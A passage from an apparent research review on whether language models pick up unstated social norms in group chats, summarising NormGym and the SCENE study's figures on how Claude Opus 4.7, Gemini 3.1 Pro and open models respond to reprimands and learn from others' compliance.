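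Some models can therefore learn a norm from compliance alone but don't look for one until someone mentions it. This doesn't explain the failures in NormGym, where the prompt tells the model to infer the norm. The chat norms are probably easier because people really do talk in these ways, so a model only has to recognise which one applies.

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) let the chat continue and had the other members react to violations. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its manner after 84.3% of reprimands, and four open models did so after 58% to 72%. Models responded more often to direct criticism (80.4%) than to mockery (61.4%).

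Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed fewer violations after their first one when they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The open models showed no such correlation. The two stronger models may therefore have learned from other members' compliance, which the models in NormGym hardly did. But the correlation could also arise without any learning from the examples, because a model that first breaks a norm late in a chat has seen more examples by then and may also have had an easier norm to follow.
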